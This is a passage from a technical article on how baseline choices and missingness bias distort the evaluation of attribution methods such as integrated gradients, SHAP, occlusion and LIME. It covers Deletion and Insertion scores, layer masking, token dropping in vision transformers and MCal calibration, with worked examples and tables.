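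On photographs, SHAP did better than random on Deletion but worse than random on Insertion at four of the five baseline values, which raises another doubt about the scores. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its noisy maps pick out scattered pixels that disrupt the network's output but carry little meaning. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes part of the drop in output during pixel flipping to isolated overwritten pixels rather than to the loss of the information they held.

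Text shows a sharper contrast. Hsieh and colleagues trained a network to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, which it did with 71 per cent accuracy. They graded the five top-ranked words of each explanation, and replaced a word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, either with zeros or with random numbers:

| Method | Insertion, zeros | Insertion, random | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, random |
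|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.63 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 2.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.31 | 0.06 | 5.64 | 2.96 |
| Occlusion | 3.61 | 0.18 | 3.81 | 2.07 |
| Expected gradients | 3.34 | 0.20 | 5.12 | 2.07 |
| Plain gradient | 2.59 | 0.06 | 5.28 | 2.57 |
| Random ranking | 0.34 | 0.10 | 6.30 | 2.63 |

SHAP and integrated gradients have the two highest Insertion scores when the test uses zeros, but they score below a random choice of words when it uses random vectors. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion also used zeros and is still among the better methods, while the plain gradient uses no baseline and also drops below random. The Insertion scores with random vectors are also all close to zero, so small differences decide the ranking.

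### The best explanation of a linear model depends on the test

Picard and colleagues show that the dependence on the test's baseline doesn't require a complicated network. Take a linear model $f = c + \sum_i a_i x_i$ and a ranking $u$ that removes feature $u_1$ first, then $u_2$, and so on. Removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The feature removed at step $k$ stays removed for that step and all later ones, $d - k + 1$ steps in total. If the Deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each step, then

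$$\mathrm{Deletion}(u) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d - k + 1)\; a_{u_k}\,(x_{u_k} - x'_{u_k}).$$

By the rearrangement inequality, the score is lowest when the largest multipliers are paired with the largest contributions. The best ranking therefore lists the features by $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$, from highest to lowest.

With zero as the test's baseline, the contribution of feature $i$ is $a_i x_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give this credit on a linear model if their own baseline is zero. RISE gives a multiple of it plus a constant, so it ranks the features in the same order. Picard and colleagues conclude that all four methods are optimal for a zero-baseline test, and that the same holds for Insertion.

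Another test adds random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to a pixel instead of replacing it. According to the paper's second proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, are optimal for this test. The published argument has a sign error. The noise adds one half to a pixel on average, so it changes the output by $a_i/2$ on average, where $a_i$ is the pixel's slope. To lower the output quickly, the test has to start with the most *negative* slopes, but a ranking by gradient starts with the most positive. In the dog-and-grass model, the slopes are −3 and 1. Adding the average noise to the dog first gives a Deletion score of 5.3. The gradient ranks the grass first, which gives a worse score of 7.3.

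Even after the correction, the best ranking under added noise depends only on the slopes, while the best ranking under a zero baseline also depends on the pixel values, so in general no single ranking can be best for both tests. The formula above already implies the broader claim that the choice of baseline determines which explanation scores best, because each fixed baseline $x'$ has its own best ranking.

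The second proposition also describes a different test from those in the paper's experiments, which replace the pixel with noise. On a linear model, replacing a pixel with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as setting it to 0.5, so the plain gradient has no special advantage in that test.

### Eleven baselines on ResNet50

Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a trained ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the test's baseline. The 11 baselines were zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the mean and median colours of the whole data set, the picture's own mean colour, and four ways of scrambling the picture. Two of the scrambling methods shuffle pixels, either across the whole picture or within a small area. The other two break the picture into waves and scramble either their strengths or their positions.

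The Deletion rankings changed so much from one baseline to another that Picard and colleagues call the score unreliable for comparing methods. Their charts show only each method's rank, so readers can't see how far apart the scores were. Methods with nearly equal scores can trade places for trivial reasons, so some of the changes may matter less than they appear to. Deletion was equally unreliable on a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

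Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50 and somewhat less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading because insertion starts from a picture with no original content, which is unlike anything in the training data. In their account, insertion favours methods that make the picture familiar again in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline.

To support this, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each intermediate picture was by its distance from the most similar training picture in the network's inner representation. They then marked the steps over which each score accumulates 80 per cent of its area. Most of these steps involved out-of-distribution pictures for Insertion, but pictures still close to normal for Deletion. They summarise this as 80 per cent of the Insertion score coming from out-of-distribution images. However, 80 per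 cent is the threshold they chose for the chart, so it shows where most of the score builds up and isn't a precise measurement of the out-of-distribution share.

The asymmetry is plausible because Deletion starts from the intact picture, where the model's output is highest, and much of the area under its curve comes from there. Two earlier papers made similar points. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores, and that these steps are near the original picture for Deletion and near the baseline for Insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers Deletion because its own Insertion test starts from a pure black image. Both papers proposed explanation methods that did better on Deletion than on Insertion, where RISE beat them, so favouring Deletion also favoured their own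 methods. Thomas Fel also co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

### Combining the two scores

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, accept that the tests disagree but propose a remedy. They start with an example in which three explanation methods change places depending on both the test and its replacement values. The replacements come either from random training pictures or from a diffusion model, which generates plausible content for the gap:

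| Rank | Most important first, training pictures | Least important first, training pictures | Most important first, diffusion | Least important first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

The Deletion test removes the most important features first. Removing the least important features first gives the same area as Insertion. Changing either the removal order or the replacement values moves integrated gradients from first place to last, while changing both restores the original ranking.

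Blücher and colleagues trace this to how quickly the output falls when the test removes features in random order. If a replacement makes the output fall quickly, even a random ranking gets a low Deletion score. A good ranking can hardly do better on Deletion, but it can still do much better than random on Insertion. A gentle replacement has the opposite effect, so the two scores are informative under different replacements.

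Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the Deletion score from the Insertion score. If $R$ is the area for a random ranking, then

$$\mathrm{Insertion} - \mathrm{Deletion} = (\mathrm{Insertion} - R) + (R - \mathrm{Deletion}).$$

The combined score adds up how far a ranking beats random in each direction, and $R$ cancels out. It is the same difference that Kim and colleagues called DiffID. Blücher and colleagues report that the combined score ranks methods consistently across 40 ways of removing features, which vary in replacement values, patch size and shape, and network. Of these choices, the replacement values had the largest effect on $R$.

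*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted the score to compare explanation pipelines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, always replacing pixels with the picture's mean colour. Using a single replacement is enough if the combined score doesn't depend on which replacement is used.

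Picard and colleagues calculated the combined score for 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines on a ResNet50, and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline, about as much as it did for the separate scores. They attribute Blücher and colleagues' earlier success with the combined score to a narrow choice of replacements. Blücher and colleagues used the data set's mean colour, pieces of training pictures, a colour from the picture itself and two ways of filling gaps from the surroundings. According to Picard and colleagues, none of these removes information as thoroughly as some of the baselines in their own test. The two results are compatible if the combined score gives stable rankings across replacements that remove less information, but not across those that remove more.

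The combined score can't remove baseline bias. In the dog-and-grass model with a black test, the grass-first ranking scores 7.125 − 6.175 = 0.95 and the dog-first ranking scores −0.95. With a white test, they score −3.05 and 3.05, so the higher-scoring ranking still changes with the baseline, as before. Subtraction cancels effects that the baseline has on all rankings equally, such as ruining the picture quickly. But baseline bias treats dark and bright features differently, so it affects some rankings more than others. Theorem A.4 also applies to both scores, and therefore to the difference between them.

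### Grading a method with its own baseline

Researchers often explain a prediction with a black baseline and then grade the explanation by blacking out pixels. On a linear model, this is circular, because the best possible ranking for a test with baseline $x'$ orders the features by $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the credit that occlusion gives with the same baseline. Occlusion therefore gets the best possible score whenever the test uses the same baseline, whether black or white, so that score is not evidence that the baseline was the right choice.

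Networks are not linear, so a method that shares the test's baseline can still get a poor score, but the two calculations are similar. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search could find the pixel order that gives the best possible test result. That order would itself be an explanation, related to occlusion. A Deletion score thus measures how closely a heatmap approaches this order, which depends on the test's baseline.

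The results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* may partly reflect this bias. On handwritten digits, with black as the test's baseline, RISE, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP tied for the best Deletion score at 0.120. All three usually treat zero as the absence of a feature. LIME, which by default fills patches with their own mean colour, scored 0.388. But LIME also assigns one importance value to each whole patch, which is coarse for a thin pen stroke, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the gap came from the baseline.

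In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues defend using the same baseline for the explanation and the test. They argue that a baseline supplies the context for interpreting an explanation, so a test that removes features in some other way can introduce its own bias. They have a point, because a heatmap made with a black baseline compares the picture with black, while a test that turns pixels white uses a different comparison. A shared baseline is reasonable for testing whether integrated gradients or SHAP better describes the effect of blacking out pixels. But it can't show whether black or white is the better baseline, and it puts methods that don't use the shared baseline at a disadvantage.

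The experiments by Cai and colleagues have this limit. They adapt the network to pictures with missing features before measuring its accuracy, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They expect integrated gradients to do better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, partly because its baseline "also defines feature absence" in the test, and they treat this predicted ranking as support for their procedure. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients scored 72.48 points, against 39.48 for SmoothGrad and 26.01 for the plain gradient. Its lead could come from describing the network better, from sharing the test's baseline, or from both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

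Sharing a baseline with the test doesn't guarantee a method the best score, though. On ImageNet, with the SwinT transformer, integrated gradients scored 3.31, well below SmoothGrad at 14.43 and expected gradients at 15.59. Cai and colleagues suggest that the network's output barely changed along much of the path from baseline to picture, or that opposing effects of different features cancelled out.

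## Is zero credit at the baseline an error?

Whether a black pixel should get credit depends on what the credit is meant to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of what each feature contributes to the prediction for $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$. By that definition, integrated gradients correctly gives a black pixel zero credit when the baseline is black.

### The contrastive defence

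The argument follows Mill's method of difference. The baseline serves as the case without the cause, so the credits give a contrastive explanation of why the model produced this output rather than its output for the baseline. Suppose two houses have different prices but the same number of bedrooms. The number of bedrooms may strongly affect house prices, but it can't explain why one of these two costs more.

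Completeness turns this into bookkeeping. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the straight line from baseline to input. The chain rule splits the slope of $g$ into one term per feature, and integrating these terms gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_i \phi_i.$$

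Each feature's credit is its share of the change in output from the baseline to the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of that change. A feature with $x_i = x'_i$ doesn't change along the line between the two points, so its share is zero.

Completeness fixes only the total credit, so it doesn't by itself require that zero. If the dog in the dog-and-grass model is perfectly black, the output is 3.8 and the all-black picture scores 3, so the credits must add up to 0.8. Giving the dog 1 and the grass −0.2 would satisfy completeness just as well as giving them 0 and 0.8. A separate requirement, called missingness, rules out the first split because it gives zero credit to any feature equal to its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey list missingness among the three axioms from which Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP in 2017, so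 the exact form of baseline bias is a deliberate part of SHAP's design.

According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sundararajan and colleagues also knew that features at their baseline value get zero credit. The article adds that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, because if the baseline value stands for a missing feature, an explanation shouldn't highlight that feature as important.

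### Averages over many comparisons

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, extend the contrastive reading to Shapley values that use many baselines. They show that such a value is an average over calculations that each compare the input with a single baseline.

One of their examples is a model that recommends job applicants to a moving company. It gives a score of 1 to men who are good lifters and 0 to everyone else. For a man who lifts well, both features are equally necessary, yet KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Splitting the average into its comparisons shows where the gap comes from:

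| Compared with | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who lifts poorly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who lifts poorly | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| A man who lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row makes sense for its own comparison. Being male can't explain why this applicant did better than another man. But 90 per cent of the applicants are men, so most of the values averaged for that feature are zero. Merrick and Taly describe this as under-crediting features with common values. They attribute the gap between the two features to the mix of applicants, since the model treats both features alike. They still interpret the explanations as contrasts, and recommend choosing reference inputs that fit the question people want answered.

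### What readers take a credit to mean

The defence would be enough if everyone read credits as comparisons with a baseline, but the literature often encourages a different reading. Sundararajan and colleagues present attribution as a way to find which pixels were responsible for a label, and suggest that it could show a doctor which part of an image led to a recommendation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* states that a credit close to zero indicates that the feature did not influence the output.

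*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the sensitivity axiom as guaranteeing nonzero credit to any feature the model depends on. The original axiom, Sensitivity(a), is weaker. A black pixel under a black baseline is a counterexample to the broader version, because it gets zero credit even if the model depends on it.

On these readings, zero credit for a black dog is a false statement whenever the network used the dog. Another model from Merrick and Taly, which recommends every man and rejects every woman regardless of lifting, shows how much can depend on the reading. KernelSHAP gives a male applicant 0.10 for being male, out of a score of 1, because nine in ten of the comparisons are with other men. An auditor looking for discrimination could easily take 0.10 for a minor influence. The credit would be 1 if he were compared only with women and 0 if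 only with men.

Another problem with pixels, noted by Ancona and colleagues, is that the placeholder value can also be a real value. A photograph of a perfectly black dog and one of a white dog blacked out along its outline contain the same numbers if the outlines and backgrounds match. A method that works only from the model, the picture and the baseline must produce the same heatmap for both, so it can't highlight the real black dog and leave the removed white one blank.

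### A fatal blood sugar reading

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* extends its blood-sugar example to a patient whose reading really is zero, which is fatal. If someone uses integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to find out why the model rates this patient as high-risk, the reading gets no credit because it equals the baseline.

An invented risk score makes the arithmetic visible. Let $s$ be blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and $a$ the patient's age in years:

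$$f = \max(0,\ 1 - s/70) + a/100.$$

Readings of 70 or more add nothing to the risk, and a reading of zero adds 1. For a patient aged 50, blood sugar gets these credits:

| Blood sugar | Risk score | Credit against all zeros | Credit against a reading of 90 at the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.93 | −0.57 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |

With the all-zero baseline, age gets 0.50 in every row, so the explanation attributes all of the risk for the patient in the first row to age. No living patient has a blood sugar reading of zero, so the row for 40 is a more realistic concern. In that row, dangerously low blood sugar appears to *reduce* the patient's risk. The figure is correct as a comparison with the baseline, because 40 is less dangerous than 0. But the all-zero baseline represents a newborn with no sugar in its blood, and no doctor would want to compare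 the patient with that.

The last column also contains a zero, for the patient with a reading of 90. This zero is useful because the doctor can see from it that blood sugar isn't the reason for this patient's risk. Zero credit at the baseline does no harm when the reader would consider the baseline value unremarkable.

### The empty space in a 7

The absence of ink can be evidence in an image of a handwritten digit, as with the empty area that keeps a 7 from looking like a 9. This is true even for white digits on black, which seem to offer the best case for treating black as absence because a black pixel has no ink.

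The empty area that matters depends on the alternative digit. When Hsieh and colleagues asked why a network had not read a 7 as a 2, their method highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete the 2. They also point out that a 1 could become a 4 or a 7 with extra white pixels to its left. None of these areas can get credit with a black baseline.

A defender can reply, with good reason, that "why a 7 and not a 9?" is also a contrastive question, and that an all-black picture is the wrong comparison for it. If the baseline is a picture of a 9, the pixels at the upper left are white in the baseline and black in the 7, so they can get credit. A black baseline instead explains why the network classified the picture as a 7 rather than giving whatever output it gives for an empty picture. Only the strokes differ between those two pictures, so only they can get credit.

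There is some evidence that networks use empty space. Ancona and colleagues tested this on the handwritten 0 whose empty middle got credit from integrated gradients but not from occlusion. They set pixels to mid-grey in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients changed it more. That fits the idea that the pixels in the middle matter as a group, although the ranking also included other pixels.

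### When a baseline is neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero. This check would have ruled out the all-zero patient as a baseline, because that patient's risk score is 1, which is higher than the score of the patient with a reading of 40. In image models, a black image gives an output near zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues read the credits as shares of the output itself.

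A small example from Sarpong and Commey shows why that reading is risky. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with both features equal to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. The output is exactly zero at both baselines, and both sets of credits add up to 1. A near-zero output at the baseline makes the *total* easy to interpret, but each feature's share still depends on the baseline.

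For photographs, the check shows that the network recognises nothing in an all-black picture, but not that black is neutral in a picture with other content. For example, the network may recognise a dog from a black, dog-shaped area surrounded by snow.

A number can't be neutral by itself either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses temperature to illustrate that integrated gradients gives the same credits after a model is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, as long as the input and the baseline are still the same actual temperatures. A default baseline of zero breaks that condition, because 0 °C is 32 °F. On a day at 0 °C, temperature would get no credit in the Celsius model but could get some in the Fahrenheit model.

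Users need a baseline value that is neutral to them as well as to the model. Some tasks have one, such as zero dollars in the investment example. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero word vector, which is rarely ambiguous because ordinary words are unlikely to match it. In medicine, a healthy reading can serve as the baseline, though doctors may disagree about what is healthy for a given patient. An ordinary colour photograph has no neutral value, because any colour may belong to the object.

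### Checking the 2026 taxonomy

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" and, for images, "almost always wrong". They also argue that credits are supposed to depend on the baseline, and that this is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or present the credits as the one true answer. These positions seem to conflict, since a researcher who openly uses black has made neither mistake. They are compatible if "wrong" means unsuited to the questions people usually ask about images.

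Their explanation of the problem uses the wrong formula. They write that with a zero baseline, every dark pixel receives a credit of magnitude $|x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i|$, which is the formula for gradient times input, not for integrated gradients, the method they are discussing at that point. The two methods can give very different credits. In their own example of saturation, $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, gradient times input uses the slope at the input and gives 0.034, while integrated gradients uses the average slope and gives 0.993.

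With black at 0, both formulas favour bright pixels, because they give a dark pixel little credit unless the slope is steep. The passage also reads as though the opposite were true and dark pixels got too much credit.

As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions. One item is the baseline, or the set of baselines and the number of samples drawn from it. Another is how the researchers turned the credits into a picture, including whether they took absolute values, clipped extremes or smoothed the result. The checklist is meant to let other researchers reproduce the credits and judge whether they suit the user's question.

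### What a heatmap leaves out

Zero credit for a black pixel correctly measures how much of the difference from an all-black picture is due to that pixel. The zero is exact however many points along the path the program uses to compute the slope. Using too few points can make other pixels' credits wrong, and completeness helps to detect this because the credits would probably fail to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The mistake with the zero comes when someone takes it to mean "the network did not use the dog".

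Stating the baseline helps to prevent that mistake in a paper, where a specialist can work out what the comparison implies. It helps much less when someone sees only the heatmap, because a patch that gets zero credit for matching the baseline looks the same as one the network ignored. Heatmaps usually leave out other information too. The maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, for example, show absolute values, so a credit of −0.15 would look the same as one of 0.15.

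A reader who knows that the baseline was black and can see the original photograph can distinguish two kinds of blank area in the map. If the area is bright in the photograph, the blank is informative, because it means that replacing those pixels with black made little difference by the method's own measure. If the area is already black, the replacement changed nothing, so the blank doesn't show whether the area mattered. A heatmap could mark this difference by hatching pixels close to the baseline value instead of drawing them in the colour for "unimportant". A black dog would then be hatched, and the reader would know to use another comparison before deciding that the dog didn't matter.

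## A separate problem: networks misread blacked-out images

Black patches can also distort an explanation regardless of how dark the object is, because the network may respond to the patches themselves. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows a flatworm photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a crossword puzzle after randomly chosen square patches were blacked out. The paper calls this missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the overwritten regions. Removal methods treat any fall in the output as evidence about what the patch contained, so this bias can affect the credit given to any feature they overwrite.

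### Either bias can occur without the other

The dog-and-grass model has baseline bias without any misreading. Suppose its formula is correct for photographs where the dog and the grass can be any brightness from black to white. Then a picture with a black dog is an ordinary input, and 3.80 is the right score for it. The dark dog still gets −0.15 under a black baseline.

Suppose a picture shows a red bird among green leaves, and every pixel is equally far from black. The network's score for "bird" rises by 1 for each visible patch of the bird and falls by 2 for each black patch anywhere in the picture, because black squares resemble a crossword puzzle. Blacking out a patch of the bird therefore lowers the score by 3, and blacking out a patch of leaves lowers it by 2. Each patch of leaves gets two thirds as much credit as a patch of the bird, although the leaves contribute nothing to the score.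 Distance from black can't explain this, since it is the same for every pixel.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. If the picture contains a patch of black shadow, the original score already includes the penalty of 2 for that patch, so blacking it out doesn't change the score. The shadow gets a credit of 0 and a patch of leaves gets 2, although neither helps to identify the bird.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

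Jain and colleagues compared blacking out image patches with removing them entirely. Removal is possible in a vision transformer but not in a convolutional network, which needs the complete grid of pixels. A vision transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. Its later layers combine information across tokens and can work with any number of them, so a program can delete a patch's token before those layers run.

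The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-S. To remove patches, Jain and colleagues blacked them out for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. They tested three removal orders (random, most salient first and least salient first), using a ResNet-50 saliency map to rank the patches.

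With half of each picture blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black patches affected it more than the loss of content did. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. When the transformer changed its prediction, it usually chose a related class.

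This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer, and it still did much better than the ResNet. Dropping the tokens instead improved the results further. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself, and the rest from dropping tokens.

For the ResNet, filling with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring caused less misreading, but people could still roughly recognise the contents of a fully blurred picture.

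Missingness bias also made LIME unreliable on the ResNet. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. Explanations with different colours agreed only slightly more than random ones. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

In a second test, which gives better evidence, Jain and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction changed. For the ResNet, removing patches in the order given by its own LIME explanation changed predictions about as fast as removing them in random order. For the transformer, following its own LIME explanation changed predictions faster than following a random ranking, the ResNet's explanation, or the explanation from another transformer trained from a different random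 start.

Training on pictures with half the patches missing largely fixed the ResNet but hardly changed the transformer, so Jain and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary when the method drops tokens. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hide patches by setting the attention those patches receive to zero, which has the same effect as dropping them. They note, however, that incomplete pictures are still unlike the training data, so they fine-tune a copy of the network to make its predictions for incomplete pictures match the original network's predictions for complete ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, but its examples only show a transformer classifying masked pictures correctly where ResNet-50 fails, which is not enough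 to support such a general claim.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a way to leave out parts of a picture without retraining a convolutional network. Their method, layer masking, passes a map of the missing region through the network along with the picture:

1. Before each filter layer, the program erases the values in the missing region. It then fills a strip just inside the region's edge with averages of neighbouring values.
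2. The layer processes the result as usual.
3. The program marks an output as present if at least one of the inputs it depends on was present.
4. When the network averages over the whole picture near the end, the program leaves out any positions that are still missing.

The strip of averages matters because a sudden jump from picture to zeros would set off the filters that detect edges.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the method on ResNet-50 by masking more and more of each ImageNet picture. The table gives accuracy averaged over all amounts of masking, with 16-by-16-pixel patches:

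| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches are filled with black or grey, removing patches at random hurts accuracy more than removing the most salient ones first. If only the lost content mattered, removing the salient patches would hurt more. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that random removal leaves scattered black squares that look like a maze or crossword, while salient patches tend to form one connected area. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does the most harm.

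Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 pictures, Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest, then measured the network's accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better explanation. Accuracy was 0.701 for LIME with black patches, 0.609 with grey patches and 0.334 with layer masking. Because the test used grey, any advantage from matching the test's fill should have gone to the grey version, but layer masking still did much better.

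### MCal: correcting the outputs

Shailesh Sridhar, Anton Xue and Eric Wong propose a cheaper repair, MCal, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. It leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its raw class scores. If $z$ is the list of scores for $m$ classes, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m$-by-$m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants. To fit them, a program takes pairs of intact and altered inputs, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and minimises

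$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(R(f(\tilde{x})),\ \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ returns all the class scores, and $\mathrm{Class}(f(x))$ is the network's prediction for the intact input. The correction is trained to recover that prediction, right or wrong, after some features have been removed. The problem is convex, so standard training methods can find the best possible $W$ and $b$. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers in total. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each of several levels, such as 10 or 20 per cent missing, and using the nearest one.

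They measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class for intact inputs and how often it does so for altered inputs. The divergence is zero if the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. For example, if a model predicts two classes equally often for intact inputs but chooses one of them 75 per cent of the time for altered inputs, the divergence is 0.13 or 0.14 in natural logarithms, depending on which set of frequencies comes first.

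The experiments used eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue (BreakHis), with black patches for missing areas. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA), with a placeholder for missing words. The tree-based program XGBoost worked on tables, with averages for missing values. "Built-in handling" in the table below means hiding patches or words from the model's attention, or using XGBoost's own code for missing values. Lower figures are better:

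| Dataset | Original model | Retrained | Built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
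| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest score on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining does better. However, MCal's training comes close to optimising this measure directly. At the minimum of the training objective, the derivative with respect to each constant in $b$ is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the intact predictions. The measure counts top predictions rather than average probabilities, so this makes a low score likely but doesn't guarantee zero.

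The measure can also count sensible changes as bias. One of the four classes in the brain-scan data is "no tumour". If most of a scan is missing, a good classifier might find fewer tumours, which would change the class frequencies. This may partly explain why hiding patches from the transformer's attention helped so little here, although dropping them had worked well for Jain and colleagues. Differences between medical images and ImageNet photographs could also be responsible.

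Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improves LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier. After correction, keeping only the highest-ranked features lowered the predicted class's score less than before, which they take as a sign of a better ranking. But removing those features also lowered the score less. These results don't show that the ranking improved, because both could mean that the corrected model is less sensitive to any missing patches.

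Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) find in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models give systematically unreliable probabilities for inputs that explanation methods have altered. Their recalibration targets the model's confidence, while MCal targets the shift towards particular classes.

### Which repairs can give a black patch credit

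Retraining can't remove the exact form of baseline bias if the method still removes patches by painting them black, because this form occurs with any network. MCal with a single correction can't remove it either, because it turns identical scores into identical corrected scores. The cap on credit for nearly black patches also remains, although either repair may change the slopes that determine it. These conclusions follow from the definitions.

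MCal with a separate correction for each level of missing features is a partial exception. Removing a black patch leaves the picture unchanged but raises the number of missing patches, which can switch the program to another correction and so change the output. The patch can then get some credit, but occlusion and the Shapley value would each give the same amount to every perfectly black patch in the picture, whether it was part of the dog or part of a shadow.

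Dropping a patch from a transformer is different, because the network then receives different inputs for "black" and "absent". In a self-attention layer, each token $j$ receives a weighted average of values from the tokens that are present:

$$o_j = \frac{\sum_k w_{jk}\, v_k}{\sum_k w_{jk}}.$$

A black patch has a token like any other, with its own value $v_i$ and positive weights $w_{ji}$. Dropping the patch removes its terms from both sums, which usually changes the average, so a black patch can get nonzero credit. *LibraGrad* (2024), which proposes an explanation method for vision transformers, excludes tokens in its evaluation for a similar reason, namely that painting a mostly black patch black doesn't remove its information.

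A nonzero credit can still be inaccurate, since dropping a token may also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the patch's content. The fine-tuning that Covert, Kim and Lee use should reduce this problem. Ideally, their fine-tuned network outputs the original network's average prediction over all pictures that match the visible patches. In the dog-and-grass model, if dogs on such grass have an average brightness of 0.5, the expected score with the dog hidden is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The dark dog then gets a credit of 3.65 − 2.3 = 1.35 instead of −0.15.

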